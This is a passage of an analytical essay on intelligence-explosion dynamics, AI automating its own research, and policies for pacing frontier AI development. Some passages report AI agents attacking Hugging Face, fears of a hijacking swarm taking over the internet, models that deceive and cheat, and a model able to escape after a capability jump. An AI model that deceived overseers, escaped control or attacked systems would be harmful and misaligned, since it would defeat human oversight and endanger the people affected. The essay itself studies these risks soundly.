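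If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A^(λ−β)*, and each doubling of *A* takes *2^(β−λ)* times as long as the last. Economists call the ratio *r = λ/β* the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the AI workforce.

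The table starts each case with a doubling that takes four months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.07 |
| First ten doublings together | 23 months | 40 months | 56 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| Time for all further doublings | Everything fits within 31 months of the start | No limit | No limit |

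In the first case, all the doublings would fit within about 31 months, however many there were. No real system could double forever, so the equation must stop applying before then. But it could hold for ten doublings, enough to multiply software efficiency a thousandfold.

That case is very fast but continuous. Software passes through every level of efficiency, and research effort, including the AI's own work, grows in step with it.

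### Estimates of the returns to research

Shah and colleagues report that Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for computer chess, which has the best historical data. That matches the slowing case in the table, though the margin of error includes 1. For four other areas, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimates were above 1, but the differences were not statistically significant.

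More recent estimates for AI itself are higher. Ho and Whitfill (2025) calculated central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, but the 90% ranges for two of the areas extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites these estimates and concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible but uncertain. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

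Averaging the three areas gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If AI research were fully automated and the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

The 17-month figure depends on *λ* as well as *r*. A *λ* of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas most economic models assume that researchers duplicate some work and cap *λ* at 1. With *λ* at 1 and *r* unchanged, the same tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. So *r* shows whether progress would speed up, but people can have different amounts of time to respond even when *r* is the same.

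Chan and colleagues explain why the real value could be lower. Past software improvements came while computing power was growing quickly, and some worked well only because of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software might improve more slowly than the record suggests. Also, nobody has tested the equations at anything like the speeds of an intelligence explosion, since economists developed them for growth of a few percent a year.

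Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimate. Most studies ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable researcher as equal to a certain number of less capable ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If adding researchers can't make up for a lack of talent, smarter AI could speed up research more than the equation allows.

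Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published several papers on this question in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out the conditions under which fully automating AI research would lead to a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled the period before full automation, when AI does a growing share of the research. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill estimated a more than 50% chance that AI will bring at least a century of technological progress within a decade. These papers make a very fast takeoff credible even without a sudden jump in capabilities.

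### Scarce computing power and other brakes

AI researchers would still have to run experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

How much a shortage of chips would slow research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research output is the harmonic mean of the two, and both start at 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output only to 1.82, and unlimited thinking raises it only to 2, so the feedback loop would soon stall. If careful thought could replace most experiments, the limit would be much higher, or there would be no limit.

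Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the question in their paper's title, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* According to Cunningham and colleagues, the study used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, and its findings were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data to mean that software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient software wouldn't solve this, because it would reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the largest training runs by the same proportion.

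But experiments might not have to get larger. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AIs doing research might get better at it. The claim that experiments must grow is the weakest part of the case against an intelligence explosion, since it assumes that AI capable of doing all other research would fail to find a way to experiment with less compute.

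Tasks that AI can't do could also hold research back. In Tadepalli's model, people concentrate on those tasks while AI does the rest. If AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is more than 360-fold. These limits are higher than the ones Amdahl's law gives for safety research, because Tadepalli assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another.

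### Whether the feedback loop has already started

AI now does much of the work inside the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

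AI can do a larger share of the work without speeding up progress. While AI took over most of Anthropic's coding, the best score on Epoch's index kept rising at roughly the same rate. AI's help may have been too weak to matter much, or it may have offset a slowdown as ideas got harder to find. The index doesn't show which explanation is right.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly by estimating how much a one-point rise on Epoch's index increases the productivity of AI research. They estimate that each point has to add at least 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They put the recent figure at about 9%, based on reported gains among engineers. If the index rises 16 points a year, 9% per point would compound to a fourfold gain in research productivity each year, and 15% to more than ninefold.

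The loop doesn't yet seem able to sustain itself, but the gap is small for such a rough calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger. In a July note from METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors called the calibration in an earlier version "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast software is improving. According to Cunningham and colleagues, existing estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold in small training runs to tenfold when calculated across every stage of development. They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs, both on a logarithmic scale. If staff make up a third of research spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, and chips make up the rest and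 grow 3.3-fold, research inputs grow about threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

Published estimates are therefore consistent with anything from a rapid slowdown to a rapid acceleration, at least in the simplest version of the model. The calculation also overstates the strength of the software feedback loop, because it treats gains that came partly from having more chips as if they came entirely from research.

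Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In his October 27 paper, he separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the fixed supply of chips must be spread over more and more tasks.

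He calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, and puts the threshold for an explosion at 1. His estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw values from these uncertainties. That share rises from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

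The 49% is an incomplete forecast. Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. A shortage of chips for experiments or training could still stop an explosion that the model predicts. He also assumes a fixed number of chips, but companies are buying more every year, which could keep progress fast even if the software loop failed.

The loop might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to check and then stalls on the rest. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that one free would cut the total cost only by half. Some processes also have a limit. A program that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its efficiency.

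A spurt in AI progress could be narrow as well as brief. AI might become superhuman at optimising software while improving slowly at work that is harder to check, such as running a company. Whether that would be safe depends on which abilities improve quickly, because an AI that can break into computer systems could cause serious harm even if it were bad at management.

### Fast progress that arrives in large steps

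Progress that looks smooth inside a company can look like a series of jumps to everyone else. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, and its software improves as in the table's accelerating case (*λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4). The software behind the first release is twice as efficient as it was at the start, but the software behind the month 28 release is about 76 times as efficient as that behind the month 24 release. The company's staff have worked with the versions in between, but its customers and regulators have not.

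Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if each release brought larger gains, society would lose the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. A continuous takeoff could therefore still let a company align its models iteratively while removing most of the warning signs the public would see.

Ord points out that the usual equations treat feedback as continuous, although an AI system can improve its successor only once per cycle of design, training and testing. He calls the length of that cycle the generation time, and proves that capability can't grow without limit by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and the infinite series of doublings ends within four years. If every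 cycle took at least a month, those four years would contain at most 48 cycles. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would never be infinite.

A minimum time between model generations would slow progress in calendar time but could make each step larger. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Suppose that during one three-month run, AI researchers found enough improvements to double software efficiency 13 times, about once a week. If the next model included all of them, its software would be about 8,000 times as efficient as its predecessor's. The whole gain would come from research effort, but nobody would have run a system of intermediate efficiency, so developers would face much the same problem as after a true jump.

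Companies could avoid such large steps by repeatedly improving an existing model or by training faster. Chan and colleagues mention both as ways around long training runs and say it isn't clear how far either can go. Both would give developers more intermediate systems to study, but would also remove one of the few things that slow progress in calendar time.

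## Slowing AI development on purpose

How fast AI improves is partly a choice. Companies decide when to start a training run, how many chips to give it and whether their newest model may work on its successor, and governments can restrict all three. Slowing development in these ways wouldn't rule out a jump, but it could make a takeoff last longer in calendar time. The benefit could be large. With the more hopeful numbers in the earlier illustration, making a gradual takeoff ten percentage points more likely cut the chance that all three main routes fail by 7.9 points.

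In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down and weren't asking anyone to do so yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

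Nate Soares thought the letter understated the danger. It mentions buying time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but he doubted that either would restrain a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, researchers would have to spend the extra time on something more effective for a slowdown to help.

### Spending a lead

The simplest way to slow down is for the leading developer to stop improving its models and work on safety until a rival catches up. It can do this without anyone else's agreement whenever its own tests or staff suggest that safety has fallen behind.

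The time gained by slowing down depends on how far behind the nearest rival is. A 120-day lead, for example, would be close to the four-month gap that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 for open models, which anyone can download. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei says that American developers are usually a few months apart, and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

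In the earlier example of trial and error, with four 120-day doublings and 60-day correction cycles, the leader would reach the point of no return in 480 days, after eight cycles. If it pauses for 120 days, it has time for ten. A longer pause gains nothing more, because a rival that keeps going will reach the point of no return on day 600.

The same pause can matter more in a faster takeoff. If the rival follows the same path 120 days later, the lead stays at 120 days no matter how steep the path is. But the rival might catch up sooner, so the table includes a case where the lead shrinks to a single doubling.

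| | Time to the point of no return | Complete correction cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 120 days, no pause | 480 days | 8 |
| Doubling every 120 days, leader pauses for 120 days | 600 days | 10 |
| Doubling every 12 days, no pause | 48 days | 0 |
| Doubling every 12 days, leader pauses for 120 days | 168 days | 2 |
| Doubling every 12 days, lead shrinks to 12 days | 60 days | 1 |

A leader can use up its lead only once, so it matters when it pauses. If it waits until its models are close to the point of no return, it can study the systems most like the dangerous one, and those systems can do more of the safety work. If AI makes safety research 4.2 times as fast, as in the earlier example, a 120-day pause would yield about as much research as 500 days without AI. But a leader that waits too long might pass the point of no return without realising it. And if the rival that catches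 up is less careful, the leader has given up its best chance to influence what happens next.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change makes some sense, because a company level with its rivals gives the world almost no extra time by stopping alone. But it also means that voluntary pauses become less dependable as the race gets closer.

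In November, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, or 70% of a 60-day correction cycle. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. One critic quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a highly partisan account, accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling it restraint. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay was deliberate, and a delay that would have happened anyway adds no extra time.

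### Agreeing on a pace

If several developers slow down together, none has to give up its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why this is hard. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. An AI company might prefer a slow race to a fast one, yet still speed up when its rivals slow down.

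Whether such an agreement holds depends on how quickly the other companies would detect cheating. Suppose a company that cheats gains 5 units a day until the others find out and the agreement collapses, while the agreement is worth 1 unit a day to each company for the remaining 300 days. If detection takes 30 days, the cheating company gains 150 units and loses 270, so it ends up worse off. If detection takes 90 days, it gains 450 and loses only 210. The incentive to cheat also grows as the race nears its end. With 100 days left, a company is better off cheating even if detection takes only 30 days, because there is less cooperation left to lose. An agreement could therefore be weakest just before the outcome becomes irreversible.

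*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, proposed three steps towards such an agreement. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal difficulties and need government support.

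He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei's call. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but give the researchers inside each company no extra time.

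Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. He said companies could police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). But Meta's delay doesn't show that a company would keep waiting while a rival overtook it, which is the problem an agreement is meant to solve.

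Karpf (2026) is more persuasive when he worries about a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit on progress could protect whichever company is ahead. But politicians have also asked companies to act together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development.

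An agreement also needs a measure of progress that everyone accepts. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, the company proposes thresholds based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *pₙ*, then

*perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)*

A model that gives every correct word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. A developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models before going beyond the first threshold. OpenAI has published its own perplexity results over time to help establish a shared measure, even though they are commercially sensitive.

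A model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text, is harder to dispute than a judgment that the model is "dangerous". But later training might make a model much better at hacking or long projects without improving its perplexity much, which is presumably why OpenAI would also use other tests.

Checking compliance is already difficult. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that evaluators are not getting the full access they were promised, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

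### Requiring evidence of safety

A law could bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law for the United States. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants developers to slow down enough to proceed safely.

According to Diario TI, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, instead of waiting until release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Companies could not exceed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, though he doesn't propose specific levels.

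He also proposes limiting how fast AI can improve itself. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic now voluntarily follows a 14-day version of this rule.

This rule applies to the feedback loop that could make a takeoff fast. Suppose each model takes 30 days to produce a successor twice as capable. Four doublings would take 120 days, enough for two correction cycles. If a 60-day wait preceded each doubling and other capability research stopped in the meantime, the four doublings would take 360 days, enough for six cycles. A 90-day wait would allow eight cycles, but a 14-day wait would still allow only two. The real gain would be smaller because people and older models would continue capability research during the wait. A company might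 also avoid the wait entirely by releasing several models that each fell just short of "much more capable".

In a 2015 blog post quoted by MIRI, Altman similarly suggested requiring people to approve each round of improvement to self-improving software. He wasn't optimistic that such measures would prevent anything except accidents, because humans would always be the weak link. If an AI system tried to deceive its overseers, they would benefit from more time only by using it to find better ways to check the system.

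Companies can also treat mandatory assessments as mere paperwork. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game, and says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it takes more seriously. Amodei's critics also question Anthropic's sincerity. Diario TI mentions an Anthropic draft law, reported in October, that would have overridden state AI laws, whereas Amodei's essay says states should be free to go further than federal law.

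The US government has already restricted access to finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show that officials can act quickly under existing powers. But the models were already trained, so the restrictions didn't necessarily slow the training of the next ones.

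President Trump has rejected a general slowdown. He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On September 29 he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It could make companies more careful, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

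Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. They have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. With a ban, lawmakers wouldn't have to decide what pace of development is safe, but they would still have to define superintelligence and enforce the limit.

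An American law would not bind Chinese developers. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't mention the pace of development. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the US treasury secretary said after a November meeting that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, and Trump still opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

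The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The accusation has some basis, because he wants to keep restrictions on chip exports so that China can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. Those restrictions make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust any offer to slow down together.

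As of early December 2026, both leading American developers publicly favour some limit on the pace of AI, but neither an enforceable agreement nor the law Amodei wants is in place. Meanwhile, Anthropic released its most powerful model yet on November 9, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

### What piles up during a pause

A common objection to slowing down is that it creates an overhang. If developers stop training larger models but manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, the unused chips and ideas accumulate. When the pause ends, developers can use them all at once.

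If the estimates cited earlier hold, the supply of AI chips will grow 3.3-fold a year and software will become three times as efficient each year. After a two-year pause, developers could have about 11 times as many chips and, with the software gains, almost 100 times as much effective computing power. A single training run that used all of it would skip many intermediate systems, even if capability still rose smoothly with inputs.

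An overhang can cancel out the benefit of a pause. Suppose developers pause for the first 360 days of the 480-day example, then immediately catch up with where they would have been. They jump three doublings and spend 120 days on the fourth. They still reach the point of no return on day 480, after eight correction cycles, but they have spent six of those cycles on the weakest system. Without the pause, they would have spread the cycles across increasingly capable systems.

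OpenAI argued in 2023 for starting early and going slowly. It said that releasing successively more powerful systems would give people, institutions and governments time to adapt while the stakes were relatively low. It also thought that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe and that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. The overhang objection supports starting early, because developers who build systems as powerful as the available chips allow leave less unused capacity for a sudden jump in capabilities later.

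Starting early leaves researchers fewer years to develop a theory of alignment before takeoff. The plan also depends on developers going slowly when it matters, but OpenAI itself expected even a transition that began slowly to probably speed up in its final stages.

The first reply to the overhang objection is that developers may not catch up completely after a pause. AI now contributes to AI research, so if developers can't build stronger models, they also lose the ideas those models would have found. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Existing models would keep contributing during a pause, but better ones wouldn't replace them every few months.

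Developers could also use up an overhang gradually. If they had 11 times as much computing power after a two-year pause, they could increase the amount they used by half every 60 days and test a new system after each increase. Reaching the full amount would take six increases, or about a year. The agreement or law behind the pause would have to stay in force for that year, when companies would be most eager to catch up.

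Governments could prevent some of the overhang by limiting the supply of chips as well as their use. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. That limit alone would leave spare chips, although companies might order fewer if they couldn't train on them. Limiting production would be more reliable but much more expensive, because the same chips also run existing models.

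The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, which can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He therefore believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

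The example supports him, with a caveat. Suppose developers start the 360-day pause when only one doubling remains, 120 days before they would otherwise reach the point of no return. Even if they catch up instantly afterwards, the pause gives them 240 more days, or four correction cycles, to work with a system close to the dangerous one. But catching up instantly would carry them straight past the point of no return. A late pause therefore buys more useful time, but it also makes resuming gradually more important.

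### Slowing down without a warning, or before a jump

Slowing AI development can work without warning signs if the rule is automatic. A limit on computing power fixed in advance, or a 60-day wait after every major new model, applies whether or not anyone has seen a model misbehave.

People still need a reason to adopt such a rule. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for calling for a slower pace. thezvi wrote that before the attack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, though he already wanted governments to prepare. In a takeoff without visible failures, an automatic rule would work just as well, but fewer people would vote for it. Governments would also have less evidence to decide how long a wait should last or when to lift a limit.

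A jump in capabilities is harder to deal with because a waiting period begins only after a company has trained a model. If the model has jumped to a dangerous level but can't yet escape or do serious harm, the wait gives people 60 to 90 days to study it. If it can already do so, forbidding the company to use it for research doesn't contain it. A risk assessment before training might not help either, since it relies on predicting what the model will be able to do, and a jump makes such predictions fail.

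Slowing AI development may not make a jump less likely. In the earlier estimate, a takeoff with 20 record-setting models had about a 25% chance of including a large, robust jump. Spreading those models over ten years instead of one doesn't change that chance, unless researchers use the extra time to learn what causes jumps.

Rules can do more about large steps that developers create themselves. Regulators could limit how much computing power a company adds from one training run to the next, and require tests partway through each run. These measures would force a company to build and examine some of the systems it might otherwise skip. They wouldn't stop a company from discovering a far better algorithm and running it on chips it was already allowed to use.
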